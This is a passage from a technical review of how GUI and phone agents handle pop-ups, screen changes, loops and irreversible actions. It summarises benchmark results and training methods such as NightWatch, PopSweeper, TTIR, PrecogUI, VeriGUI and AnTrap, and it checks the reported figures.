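| Tasks completed (%) | 66.3 | 68.0 |
| Steps with a premature screenshot (%) | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| Steps with a stale action (%) | 17.4 | 8.3 |
| Wasted share of time (%) | 16.3 | 7.7 |
| Seconds per task outside the agent's reasoning | 197.4 | 132.7 |
| Total seconds per task | 666.0 | 614.7 |

NightWatch cut the time spent outside the agent's reasoning by a third, but total time by only 8%, because the main model's reasoning takes up most of the time on a task. Success rates stayed about the same.

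The fall in stale actions is also less impressive than it seems, because the count includes changes far from the target. The share of actions with a change at the target itself fell from 1.2% to 0.8%.

Voided actions cannot explain much of the improvement on OSWorld, because NightWatch voided only 0.03 actions and interrupted the agent 0.48 times per task. Better screenshot timing probably explains most of it. A screen that is still moving when the harness captures it will usually change again before the next action, so one badly timed screenshot can count as both premature and the source of a stale action.

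A version that only waited for the pixels to stop changing spent 179.8 seconds per task outside the agent's reasoning, compared with 113.1 for NightWatch in a matching run. Learning which motionless screens have finished loading therefore seems to save a good deal of time.

### Did NightWatch complete more tasks?

On DynaCU-Bench, MiMo's success rate rose from 39.5% without NightWatch to 44.2% with it. Over 147 attempts (49 tasks, three runs each), that is 65 successes instead of 58. The standard deviation across the three runs was 4.2 points without NightWatch and 5.1 points with it. If the runs are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.8 points, so the 4.7-point gain could easily be due to chance.

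Other results support this. NightWatch and the ordinary agent each solved 53.1% of tasks at least once in three tries, and with Qwen3.8-27B both scored 34.7%. Two runs of the same two-second wait scored 39.5% and 33.3%, a larger difference than NightWatch's gain. Compared with the lower score, NightWatch would be ahead by 10.9 points, so the size of its gain depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

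The evidence that the void works as intended is stronger. When Su and colleagues switched it off, the share of actions whose target had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%. In one game, the agent had to hit a mole that moved between holes. NightWatch discarded a click on a hole that the mole had just left, and the agent then hit the mole in its new hole. The agent won this game in all three runs with NightWatch and in none without it.

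NightWatch seems good at preventing badly timed actions, but the experiments do not show that it helps agents complete more tasks overall.

### Keep, restart or update?

After NightWatch voids a tap, the agent has to plan its next action again, which takes seconds. Chen and Wang compared this kind of restart with two alternatives on the synthetic tasks introduced earlier. Their controller, Chronotope, can keep the planned action, restart the model with a new screenshot, or update only the part that has changed, such as the click's position.

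The table gives the number of successes in 100 trials with Qwen3.8-27B. Chen and Wang report no restart result for the moved button.

| What changes on the screen | Keep | Restart | Update |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Balloon drifts at 1 pixel per second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps 96 pixels once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
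| A new login code replaces the old one | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| A banner pushes a button down | 0 | – | 100 |
| A named balloon drifts among others at 8 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 99 |

Restarting worked when the screen changed once and then stayed the same, as with the jump and the new code. A late banner on a phone usually changes the screen only once, so restarting would probably work there too, though the agent would take about twice as long.

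With the balloon moving at 2 pixels per second, restarting made the agent miss every time, although it always hit without restarting. The balloon drifted far enough to trigger a restart even though the original click would still have hit. The second model call added several seconds, up to 6.1 in these experiments, so the newer position it aimed at was also out of date by the time of the click. The original click probably had only a few pixels to spare at this speed, since it missed at 4 pixels per second, so a slightly longer second call could cause a miss.

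When something on the screen moves, a harness should therefore check whether the original tap would still hit its target before restarting. NightWatch does something similar by checking the target instead of the whole screen, but it cannot correct the position without another call to the main model.

An update is much faster, taking a median of 1.2 milliseconds. The controller keeps the decision to click the balloon and replaces only the coordinates.

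This works only if the decision is still right. In the trading task, a new click position doesn't help if the agent should now sell instead of buy. The same could happen on a phone if a free delivery becomes an expensive one just before the agent taps "Pay". Even if the button hasn't moved, the agent needs to reconsider whether to press it.

Chen and Wang also wrote each update for a specific task, so the software was already set up to follow a balloon, read a four-digit code or find the "Continue" button. A general phone agent would have to work out for itself which details of an action can change and where to find their new values. Another model could do this, but Chen and Wang point out that calling it repeatedly would bring back the delay that updates are meant to avoid.

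### What remains to be shown on phones

Most of the evidence from phones so far is about waiting for the screen to be ready. Feng and colleagues tested scripts and automatic explorers on Android, and Ikeura and colleagues used recordings of agents on physical phones. AOI, PUSV, NightWatch and Chronotope have results only from desktop programs, web pages or synthetic tasks.

*UIAnchor* (2026) describes a phone agent that, before acting, estimates how confidently it can locate the target on the current screen. This avoids PUSV's problem with harmless animations, because an ad playing elsewhere on the screen does not make "Pay" harder to find. But a confident match can still be wrong, as in the earlier example where the "Reorder" button belonged to a different meal.

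Coati, the agent by Ying and colleagues, runs a check before actions that are hard to undo, such as tapping "Submit", "Send" or "Pay". A fast model checks whether the screenshot shows every value the task requires. This could catch an order for two copies when the user asked for three. The check adds only about one model call per task, because such buttons are rare. However, it is designed for incomplete forms and would miss a price that changes after the screenshot.

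It is unclear whether continuous watching would be fast enough on a phone. NightWatch's watcher took about a quarter of a second for each check before an action, running on an NVIDIA L40S, a data-centre graphics card. A phone would be slower, and running the watcher would use battery power throughout the task. Running it on a server would mean sending a stream of the user's screen, including private messages and payment details.

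The thresholds may also not suit phone apps. Su and colleagues used the same ones for desktop programs and web pages, which is encouraging, but phone apps add on-screen keyboards, swipe animations and full-screen advertisements. A watcher that treats too many of these as important changes would keep restarting the agent, while one that ignores advertisements too readily could miss one covering the "Pay" button.

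## How can an agent clear an interruption and return to its task?

To recover from an interruption, an agent has to notice that something is wrong, identify the problem, undo or dismiss it, and confirm that it has returned to the task.

In the earlier example, a tap on "Reorder" brought up an offer of a trial membership. The agent recognises that this is an offer the user did not ask for, not the basket, and taps the cross. It then has to find out whether the offer blocked its first tap, leaving the basket empty, or the app registered it, in which case a second tap on "Reorder" could add the noodles twice.

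Most recovery methods strengthen only one or two of these steps.

### PopSweeper: finding the close button

Pop-ups also disrupt automated app tests, where they can block a script's tap or send the script to an advertiser's website. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *PopSweeper*, built a tool that watches the screen during a test and tells the script where to tap to close a pop-up. It works in three stages:

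1. It samples the screen every 100 milliseconds and skips any frame whose colours closely match those of the previous one.
2. An image classifier decides whether a pop-up is blocking the app. If it says yes, a second classifier checks the answer, which reduces false alarms.
3. An object detector looks for the close button and returns its coordinates.

The classifiers and detector together take about 60 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card, far less than a typical agent's model call.

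In controlled tests, PopSweeper recognised 93.5% of blocking pop-ups (the paper gives 92.4% in one place). It both recognised the pop-up and found the close button in 141 of 167 cases (84.4%). On recordings of other popular apps, it recognised 31 of 34 pop-ups and found the close button for 27. It handled every pop-up in 19 of the 25 apps that had any.

Close buttons were especially hard to find on full-screen pop-ups. In a small sample from popular apps, the detector found 37.5% of the close buttons on full-screen pop-ups and 81.8% on those that covered part of the screen. Many of the buttons on full-screen pop-ups used text or an unusual design instead of a cross.

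Guo and colleagues replayed recordings and compared PopSweeper's coordinates with the correct ones. The tests therefore measure the second and third steps of recovery, but not whether the app accepted the tap or the task resumed. Resuming is easier for a script, which can go to its next line, than for an agent that has to remember its goal. PopSweeper also does not check whether the task needs the pop-up.

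### Four questions before each action

Test-Time Introspective Recovery (TTIR), the module that Liu and colleagues built for AndroidReality, covers all four steps and requires no training. Before each action, the agent's own model uses the screenshot and recent actions to answer four questions, one for each of the common mistakes described earlier.

| Question | Sign of trouble | Recovery routine |
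|---|---|---|
| Is the agent stuck? | It keeps repeating an action that has not worked | Try a different target or route |
| Did the last action work? | Its intended effect is missing from the screen | Try another way to get the same effect |
| Is something in the way? | A pop-up, advertisement or notification covers the app | Close or decline it, and do nothing else with it |
| Is the agent still on course? | The screen does not belong to the task | Go back or reopen the right app |

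Each recovery routine has a narrow goal. For example, while closing a pop-up, the agent is not allowed to sign up for an offer or work through a fake security check. The routine also has a limited number of actions, so it can't loop endlessly. When it reaches that limit, the main agent takes over again, even if the problem remains.

TTIR reduced GUI-Owl-7B's failures on the 116 tasks from 44 to 35 without disturbances and from 60 to 50 with them. However, the same paper reports that the model succeeded on 63.8% of tasks without disturbances, which implies 42 failures rather than 44. From that baseline, TTIR would have reduced failures by seven instead of nine.

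TTIR seems to have made the agent better in general, with little effect on its robustness drop. Before TTIR, the agent failed 16 more tasks with disturbances than without them, and with TTIR it failed 15 more. If the agent's failures without disturbances before TTIR are counted as 42, the difference shrank from 18 tasks to 15. Liu and colleagues designed the routines after reading the agents' failures on these same tasks, so the benefit could be smaller on new ones.

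The four questions require at least one extra model call at every step, even when nothing is wrong. If answering them takes as long as choosing an action, the agent's thinking time doubles. The small model that took 8.57 seconds per step on a Galaxy phone would then take more than 17 seconds. If the agent acts on the screenshot it had before the questions, the time spent answering them also adds to the observation-to-action gap, so the screen has more time to change.

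### PrecogUI: looking for trouble in advance

The agent in *PrecogUI* tries to anticipate some problems. It combines a general model (Gemini 2.5 Pro in the main tests) with a memory of past screens, a model that predicts the next screen, and a controller that checks results and handles recovery.

The memory stores the layout of each screen as a list of elements, with their types and positions. If a past screen showed an interruption, the memory also holds the action that dealt with it. To compare the current screen with a stored one, the system pairs up elements that overlap and calculates

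$$S = \frac{2m}{n_1 + n_2}$$

where $m$ is the number of pairs and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of elements on the two screens. If the current screen has 10 elements, the stored one has 12 and nine of them pair up, the similarity is 18/22, or 0.82. When a stored interruption is similar enough, the agent reuses its remedy. However, the comparison ignores text, so a dialog for declining a free trial could look the same as one for cancelling an order.

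The second part predicts which elements will appear after each possible action, and where. It does not predict text or pictures. Simple rules then look for signs of trouble in the predicted layout:

- A large element that covers several controls suggests a pop-up.
- A screen with almost no elements suggests a blank page.
- A layout that has barely changed suggests that the action will fail or the app will freeze.

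The agent discards risky actions and scores the rest by how much they should change the screen:

$$\text{score} = (1 - S)\,w$$

Here $S$ is the similarity between the current layout and the predicted one, and $w$ is 0 for a severe problem and 1 if there is none.

A large change on the screen is an unreliable sign of progress. Confirming a dialog can be correct and change very little, while an accidental tap can open a whole new page. Correct actions with small changes made up 8.6% of the test data, and wrong actions with large changes made up 5.2%. Judging by the score alone gave the wrong result for 72.4% of the first group and 68.1% of the second. Adding the rules and the check after the action cut these error rates to 18.3% and 12.7%.

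Even with better training, a model may also be unable to predict whether an advertisement will appear, because that can depend on a remote server and the current layout may contain no sign of it. At best, the model can learn that pop-ups often follow certain actions.

The controller also needs rules for interruptions already on the screen. To dismiss a pop-up, the agent taps a cross, "Close", "Cancel" or "Later". If it finds none of these, it presses back once, waits briefly and looks again. It gives a blank page a moment to load before going back or refreshing. If a tap has no effect, it retries once with a more precise target and, if that fails, looks for another route. After the screen rotates, it renumbers the elements, finds its target by type and text, and checks that the target is active.

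The researchers tested the system on InterfereBench, their own set of 1,160 tasks in 34 apps. The table shows the success rate in percent after they added each part of the system.

| System | Clean | Disturbed | Robustness drop (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Basic agent | 70.9 | 41.5 | 29.4 |
| With memory | 74.8 | 52.1 | 22.7 |
| With memory and prediction | 77.1 | 61.8 | 15.3 |
| Full system | 79.2 | 68.4 | 10.8 |

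Unlike TTIR, these additions helped much more on disturbed tasks than on clean ones. The scores are for tasks with step-by-step instructions. When the full system received only the overall goal, it scored 52.7% on clean tasks and 41.6% on disturbed ones.

The memory works best when the same interruptions recur. With no stored entries, the full system still solved 53.8% of the disturbed tasks. Fifty entries raised this to 60.4%, and the benefit levelled off at about 500 entries. The researchers filled the memory from training recordings in the same benchmark, so it may have contained pop-ups very similar to those in the test.

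Old memory entries can make an agent perform worse. After five simulated rounds of app updates, a system that never discarded entries scored 49.6%, less than the system with an empty memory. One that tracked app versions and gave less weight to old entries scored 65.4%.

### Checking whether an action worked

An agent cannot recover from a failed tap if it believes the tap succeeded. *GUI-Reflection* (2025) attributes this weakness to training data, because most agents learn from recordings that rarely show mistakes or how to correct them. It proposes adding practice in recognising and correcting mistakes to three stages of training, using automatically generated examples.

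*Don't Act Blindly* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriGUI, an agent that writes down the effect it expects from each action and compares it with the new screenshot at the next step. For example, if it expected a tap to open the basket but still sees the list of past orders, it marks the tap as failed and looks for the cause.

To create practice failures, the researchers paired an unchanged screen with a history that listed the action as done. They then trained the agent with reinforcement learning, giving it 1 point for a correct judgement about its last action and deducting 0.5 for a false report of failure and 2 for a false report of success. The larger penalty strongly discouraged the agent from assuming that its actions had worked.

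The table shows how often models repeated a failed action and how often they chose a correct recovery, in percent. VeriGUI-3B and VeriGUI-7B started from the Qwen models of the same size.

| Model | Repeated the failed action | Chose a correct recovery |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.0 | 35.0 |
| VeriGUI-3B | 24.3 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.5 | 34.1 |
| VeriGUI-7B | 15.6 | 52.5 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 13.4 | 45.5 |
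| GPT-5.1 | 11.0 | 21.9 |

GPT-5.1 repeated its mistakes least often but also recovered least often. To recover, an agent evidently has to find the right alternative as well as avoid repeating its mistake. GPT-5.1 also had trouble locating elements in the ordinary version of this test, which probably explains part of its low score.

The training results support *GUI-Reflection*'s diagnosis. When Zhang and colleagues trained the 3B model only on successful steps, its recovery rate fell from 35.0% to 29.7%. The rate rose to 45.5% when failures made up 30% of the training examples, and to 51.1% with reinforcement learning. But the test failures had the same form as those used in training, which favours VeriGUI in the comparison with other models.

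On AndroidWorld, without inserted disturbances, VeriGUI-7B solved 25.1% of tasks, compared with 14.9% for the model it started from. The best current agents solve far more. Writing and checking expectations raised the 7B model's time per step from 1.29 to 2.40 seconds. In a test on recorded tasks, its time per task rose proportionally less, from 11.3 to 14.6 seconds, because it escaped from loops sooner.

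VeriGUI learned only from failures that leave the screen unchanged. In the case of the membership offer, the tap does change the screen, but not in the expected way. Neither of the agent's two possible verdicts, "success" and "no change", describes this well. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have yet to cover wrong pages, partly completed changes and crashes.

### Going back after a wrong turn

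*BacktrackAgent* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that backs out of wrong pages. After each action, a simple rule checks whether the page changed, and a trained model judges whether the new page helps with the task. If either check fails, the agent returns to the previous page and another model proposes a new action.

On Mobile3M, a collection of tasks in real phone apps, using the rule and the trained model together raised the success rate from 48.5% to 54.1%. The rule alone reached 48.8%, and the trained model alone reached 53.7%. Most of the mistakes the system could correct must therefore have changed the page, which suggests that VeriGUI's unchanged screens cover only part of the problem.

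The trained model needed to see the real result of an action to judge it well. When Wu and colleagues instead marked the intended action on the screenshot from before the action, the gain fell from 5.7 points to 0.7. An agent often cannot tell that an action is wrong until after taking it, which is a serious limitation when the action is a payment.

Going back was also easier in this test than it would be on a phone. Mobile3M contains a map of recorded pages, so the software can return to an earlier one exactly as it was. On a live app, the back button might discard a half-finished form or, as in the PDF reader described earlier, open another ad.

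### What do false alarms cost?

BacktrackAgent's results show how a recovery system can cause new errors. The table sorts an average 100 actions on Mobile3M by whether each was correct and whether the system raised an alarm.

| | Wrong action | Correct action |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alarm | 8.5 | 2.8 |
| No alarm | 11.0 | 77.7 |

The system missed more than half of the wrong actions, and a quarter of its alarms were false. It corrected 2.4 wrong actions per 100 but also replaced 0.8 correct ones with wrong ones, for a net gain of about 1.6. These checks nearly doubled processing time per step, from 1.0 to 1.9 seconds.

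Even a low rate of false alarms adds up over a long task. The system flagged about 3.5% of correct actions as possible errors. If these false alarms were independent, an agent that took ten correct actions would have a 30% chance of triggering at least one.

False alarms are a greater problem when interruptions are rare. PopSweeper wrongly flagged 14 of 255 ordinary screenshots, or 5.5%. In its test set, 40% of the screenshots contained pop-ups, so most alarms were correct. But only about 1% of the Rico screenshots that Guo and colleagues examined had a blocking pop-up. In 10,000 such screenshots, PopSweeper would correctly flag about 98 pop-ups and wrongly flag about 540 ordinary screens, so roughly 85% of its alarms would be false.

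Most of these alarms would do no harm, because PopSweeper usually finds no close button on an ordinary screen and so returns no coordinates. An agent that pressed back after every alarm would do much worse. It is safer to start with a harmless step, such as waiting briefly and taking a new screenshot, and to leave the page only if the problem remains.

### Payments and other irreversible actions

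An agent cannot undo every mistake. In the tests of *PrecogUI*, the agent used its recovery procedure in 18.6% of runs on InterfereBench, and 71.2% of those runs then resumed successfully. In 2.7% of all runs, the researchers' software had to restart the task from the beginning. That works in a test, but in real use, restarting a food order does not cancel one that has already gone through. The researchers therefore excluded purchases and messages from their tests, and they recommend that a real product ask the user to confirm such actions.

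Retrying is especially risky when the result of a payment is unclear. Suppose the agent taps "Place order" and the app crashes before showing a confirmation. Under TTIR, the agent would look for another way to get the missing effect, which could mean placing the order again. The agent should first look for the order in the app's order history or for a confirmation email. If it can't tell whether the order went through, it should ask the user.

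*PhoneHarness* (Li, Fang et al., 2026) sorts sensitive tasks into three groups: those an agent may complete, those that require the user's confirmation first, and those it must never do automatically. It also checks whether the agent acted before receiving permission, because asking afterwards doesn't protect the user. The four pairs of models tested refused dangerous actions in 80 to 90% of cases, so a model's own judgement is an unreliable safeguard. The harness could instead block any tap on "Pay" until the user has agreed.

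An agent can usually close an advertisement or a rating prompt without asking the user. If it asked about every pop-up, it would be tiresome to use, and people might start approving its requests without reading them. It should ask when the available choices would spend money, send a message, share private data or delete something, and the user's instruction does not say which to choose. It should also ask when it has used up its recovery attempts, instead of returning to a task it no longer understands.

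### Avoiding the interruption

Users can sometimes prevent ads from loading. *One UI 9 is hiding a clever feature that blocks in-app ads* (Wate, 2026) describes a setting on Samsung phones that cuts chosen apps off from the internet. It works for apps that can run offline, such as a simple puzzle game, but would make a food delivery app useless. Ads that the app has already downloaded can still appear until the user clears its stored data. The phone also sometimes shows an "Access Blocked" pop-up banner, which an agent would need to ignore.

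PhoneHarness's agent sends direct commands to the phone or uses software tools for jobs such as searching the web or sending email, and taps through an app only when it has no reliable alternative. When it sends an email through a tool, it doesn't open the email app, so it can't run into that app's pop-ups.

Li and colleagues compared the model Seed2.0-Pro on its own with the same model in PhoneHarness. The table shows success rates in percent.

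| Type of task | Tasks | Model alone | With PhoneHarness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Phone settings and functions | 30 | 83.3 | 96.7 |
| One app, operated through the screen | 30 | 76.7 | 63.3 |
| Work that tools can assist | 35 | 28.6 | 74.3 |
| Several apps | 29 | 65.5 | 65.5 |
| All tasks | 124 | 62.1 | 75.0 |

PhoneHarness solved 16 more tasks overall. It solved 16 more of the tasks that tools can assist and four more involving phone settings and functions, but four fewer in single apps. No pop-ups were inserted in the tests, so the results don't measure how many interruptions the tools avoided.

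Advertisements, login pages and permission requests still caused some failures in tasks that depended on the screen. These would usually include tasks in a delivery app, since most phone apps offer agents no other interface.

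## Does training on disturbed apps make agents more robust?

Developers can train a model on disturbed apps instead of adding a recovery module. In the main phone experiment, this training made two small agents much better at handling pop-ups but hardly helped them escape from loops.

### What demonstrations leave out

Most phone agents first learn by imitation, which researchers call supervised fine-tuning. Developers record people or other agents completing tasks, then train the model to choose the recorded action at each step. If the recordings come from a food delivery app without pop-ups, the model trains on thousands of menus and baskets without ever practising how to close a membership offer that covers the basket.

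The recordings also contain few mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, explains that a single wrong action can take an agent to screens missing from its training data. This problem, known as covariate shift, makes further mistakes more likely.

Cao, Duan and colleagues (2026) add a practical reason in *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report*. Many commercial apps do not run properly on emulators, so recordings made there lack the apps' CAPTCHAs, expired logins and payment checks. Developers also tend to discard failed runs, which removes examples of agents recovering.

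### How GRPO works

In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks itself and receives a reward for success. The AnTrap experiment used a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO):

1. The agent attempts the same task several times, with enough randomness that the attempts differ.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure.
3. The algorithm calculates each attempt's advantage, which measures how its reward compares with the group's average.
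4. Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

The advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $\mathrm{std}(r)$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Whichever result is rarer, success or failure, has a stronger effect per attempt. If three of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625}$, or about 0.484. Each success then has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = 1.29, and each failure has one of (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77. If seven attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of only 0.38, while the single failure has one of −2.65.

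GRPO also limits how far one update can change the model. It divides the probability of each piece of output under the new model by its probability under the old one. In AnTrap's runs, raising this ratio above 1.2 did not further improve the training objective when the advantage was positive, and neither did lowering it below 0.8 when the advantage was negative.

Every action in an attempt gets the same advantage, so if the agent closes an advertisement correctly but then orders the wrong dish, training makes both actions less likely. The algorithm needs many attempts to separate the good action from the bad one.

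If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *ENVS*, give the probability that a group of $G$ attempts contains both results as

$$1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on each attempt. With eight attempts, this is about 98% when $p$ is 37.5%, but only 34% when $p$ is 5%. A disturbance that makes a task too hard can therefore leave the agent with nothing to learn from. *UI-Mem* (2026) reports that most groups in its ordinary GRPO runs consisted entirely of failures. Its own system guides some of the attempts with stored experience, so that more groups include a success.

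### AnTrap's training experiment

Gan and colleagues trained GUI-Owl-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 600 tasks, with eight attempts per task. They created the tasks by varying details of the benchmark's tasks, and excluded any that overlapped with the test. They trained each agent once without traps and once with each of ten kinds of trap, starting from the original model each time. In an additional run, all ten kinds appeared at random.

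The table shows GUI-Owl-7B's success rates in percent. In the "same trap" column, each trap's row shows the result for a different version of the agent, trained only on that trap. The first figure in that column is the average of all ten versions on undisturbed tasks.

| Test condition | Before training | Clean training | Training on the same trap | Training on all ten traps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
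| No trap | 63.1 | 69.9 | 69.5 | 69.1 |
| External interruption | 43.2 | 45.3 | 54.2 | 46.2 |
| Visual obscuration | 57.6 | 58.9 | 66.5 | 59.7 |
| Temporal conflict | 40.7 | 41.9 | 45.8 | 42.4 |
| Visual hallucination | 58.9 | 59.7 | 64.0 | 60.2 |
| Grounding error | 59.3 | 62.7 | 67.4 | 62.3 |
| Type mismatch | 55.5 | 58.5 | 64.0 | 58.1 |
| Intent deviation | 57.2 | 55.5 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| State deadlock | 42.4 | 42.8 | 44.9 | 43.2 |
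| Context disruption | 26.3 | 27.5 | 29.2 | 27.1 |
| Loop | 35.6 | 36.0 | 36.4 | 36.0 |

Training on pop-ups and other external interruptions raised the score by 11 points, or 26 of the 236 test tasks. Training on loops raised it by less than one point, or two tasks. UI-TARS-1.5-7B showed the same pattern. Its score with external interruptions was 28.0% before training, 29.2% after clean training and 36.4% after trap training. With loops, the corresponding scores were 20.8%, 21.2% and 21.6%.

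For the two agents together, training on the same trap used in the test added 8 to 11 points for disturbances on the screen, 3 to 9 for altered actions, 4 to 5 for false or outdated screenshots given to the model, and less than 3 for traps that lasted several steps.

Clean training improved GUI-Owl-7B on undisturbed tasks but made it less robust by the usual measure. Its clean score rose by 6.8 points, while its average score over the ten traps rose by 1.2, from 47.7% to 48.9%. The average robustness drop therefore grew from 15.4 to 21.0 points. This fits Liu and colleagues' suggestion that additional training alone does not close the gap between clean and disturbed performance.

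Training on the same trap used in testing raised the average score with traps to 53.3%. The score without traps rose by a similar amount, so the average gap between the two remained about 16 points. The gap narrowed from 19.9 to about 15 points for external interruptions but widened from 27.5 to about 33 for loops. Trap training raised the agent's success under most traps but clearly narrowed the gap for only some of them.

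### Why did training help so little with loops?

Gan and colleagues suggest that the agents rely too much on the current screenshot and too little on earlier steps. A pop-up is visible in the current screenshot, and an agent that closes it can carry on with the task. But in a loop, each page can look normal, so the agent has to remember that it has already left this page to notice the problem.

Another possible explanation is that the agents rarely escaped from loops during training, so GRPO had few successes to reinforce. But this is probably not the whole reason. Before training, UI-TARS-1.5-7B solved fewer tasks with shifted taps (17.8%) than with loops (20.8%), yet training raised its score by 7.6 points with shifted taps and by only 0.8 with loops.

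The test's step limit may also have limited the gains. The phone can stop responding for up to a quarter of the normal step allowance, but the test extends that allowance by only 15%, so an agent could recognise the problem and still run out of steps. People solved 93.2% of these tasks, so an efficient user can usually finish within the limit. There is no human score for loops, so it is harder to tell how much an agent could improve there.

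### Do the gains carry over to new interruptions?

Gan and colleagues trained and tested each version on the same kind of trap, so their results do not show whether training on pop-ups would help with other problems, such as a frozen app. The pop-ups in training and testing probably came from the same set of 92 prepared messages, so an agent could have learned to recognise those pop-ups without learning to handle unfamiliar ones.

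A user also needs one agent that can handle every kind of disturbance. The version of GUI-Owl-7B trained on all ten traps solved 46.2% of tasks with external interruptions, barely more than the 45.3% after clean training. Gan and colleagues think that mixing the traps left too little training on each one and that more tasks might help. This is plausible, since each kind of trap appeared only about a tenth as often, but they did not test it. Both agents in the experiment were 7-billion-parameter models, and neither was given supervised fine-tuning on examples of recovery.

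Zhou and colleagues tested agents on interruptions not used in training, though on desktop computers. They wrote 153 programs that create disturbances, such as notifications, dialogs and a simulated second user working in another window. They used 129 for training and the other 24 for testing.

The ENVS paper compares two ways of training UI-TARS-1.5-7B. ENVS, the method it introduces, tries different actions on live desktops, keeps the successful runs and uses them for supervised fine-tuning. ARPO is a form of GRPO that also reuses past successes. The table shows the percentage of 300 tasks that each version solved at least once in eight tries.

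| Training | Tested without interruptions | Tested with new interruptions |
|---|---:|---:|
| No further training | 22.7 | 20.3 |
| ENVS, clean | 30.3 | 28.3 |
| ENVS, with interruptions | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| ARPO, clean | 26.7 | 23.7 |
| ARPO, with interruptions | 22.3 | 21.7 |

With ENVS, the agent trained on interruptions solved only two more of the interrupted tasks than the agent trained without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With ARPO, the agent trained on interruptions did worse than the one trained without them, even when the test included interruptions.

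This happened even though Zhou and colleagues had tried to keep the training manageable. They added no interruptions to tasks that the agent solved less than 10% of the time, and three to five to tasks it solved at least half the time. They also used the same schedule of interruptions for every attempt in an ARPO group, so that an attempt would not fail just because its schedule was harder.

The experiment may understate the benefit of such training, because the interruptions were mild. They lowered the original model's score by only 2.4 points, so training had little to recover. In AnTrap, external interruptions also lowered this model's score by only 1.7 points, but most of the other agents lost more than 9 points.

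### Training on physical phones

Xiaomi took a broader approach with Xiaomi-GUI-0, a 30-billion-parameter agent. Cao and colleagues collected training data from 100 heavily used commercial apps on hundreds of physical phones, and added emulators for apps that ran reliably on them. The phones' different brands and screen sizes also exposed the agent to different layouts. But before using the phones, the team logged in to the apps and dealt with likely sources of interference, such as permission prompts.

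The training data include about 5,000 examples of abnormal states, sorted into 14 types. The agent learns to close advertisements and unimportant pop-ups, but to stop and return control to the user for a CAPTCHA, a password or a payment check. In AnTrap, by contrast, an agent gets credit only for completing the task.

Cao and colleagues also made training data from the agent's own failures. In one method, a person replays a failed run, finds the first decisive mistake and supplies the correct action. In another, a stronger "teacher" model scores every step. If the scores stay low for several steps, the teacher takes over, brings the agent back to a workable page and lets it continue, so the recording includes both the mistake and the recovery.

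If a recording shows an agent tapping a frozen button five times before pressing "back", a model that imitates every step will learn to keep tapping. Cao and colleagues therefore kept the repeated taps in the history but removed them from the actions the model had to copy, so it learned to press "back" after several failed taps. After this supervised training, they ran two rounds of reinforcement learning, the second in live apps, with a method related to GRPO.

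Xiaomi-GUI-0's developers tested it on RealMobile, their own set of 100 tasks in 14 apps on physical phones. It solved 72.0% of the tasks, compared with 21.0% for UI-Venus-1.5, an open model of the same size. On AndroidWorld, the two were almost level, at 78.9% and 77.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general commercial model, beat both on RealMobile with 85.0%.

The large gap on RealMobile suggests that training in real apps helps, but Cao and colleagues did not compare the agent with a version trained without the abnormal examples, so it is unclear how much those examples contributed. The agent also trained on many of the test apps, such as Weibo and Bilibili, so its score is little evidence of how it would perform in unfamiliar apps. It did worst on the tasks that tested whether it respected safety limits and recognised impossible requests, solving seven of 16.

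### Apps the agent has never seen

In *Generalization in Online Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much GRPO training helps on new tasks and apps. They trained UI-TARS-7B-SFT on AndroidWorld tasks without disturbances, with eight attempts per task, and held back different parts of the benchmark for testing.

| What was new in the test | Gain from training (points) |
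|---|---:|
| Details of a known task, such as names and dates | 21.8 |
| The type of task, in a known app | 15.7 |
| The app itself | 8.3 |

The test on new apps had only 48 tasks, so a gain of 8.3 points means four more tasks completed. On both new task types and new apps, test scores levelled off early while the agent kept improving on its training tasks.

The agent improved with a little practice in the new apps. Gu and colleagues gave it eight practice tasks in each app and 50 further training steps. Training a separate version for each app added 10.4 points, and these versions scored 6.3 points higher than a single version trained for all the new apps. But the practice relied on programs that check whether each task succeeded, which most commercial apps do not offer. *CoAdapt-GUI* (2026) describes another method for continuing to adapt agents after they encounter an unfamiliar app.

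In *Same Tasks, Different Apps*, Tran, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested agents that were already trained. Their benchmark gives an agent the same request in several apps, such as setting an alarm for 6 pm in different clock apps. Across 11 agents, the average success rate was 38.7% in AndroidWorld's original apps and 27.3% in new ones.

Agents that scored high in the original apps tended to lose the most points in the new ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, lost 29.0 points on tasks taken from AndroidWorld. But high scorers have more points to lose, and some of the new apps may be harder to use. Tran and colleagues checked that a person could complete every task, but not whether people found the new apps as easy to use as the originals.

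Giving five of the agents a list of general steps for each task raised success by 3.2 points in five categories of app and lowered it by 3.5 in the other five. Such a list doesn't show where the buttons are in an unfamiliar app, so planning alone is unlikely to solve the problem of new layouts.

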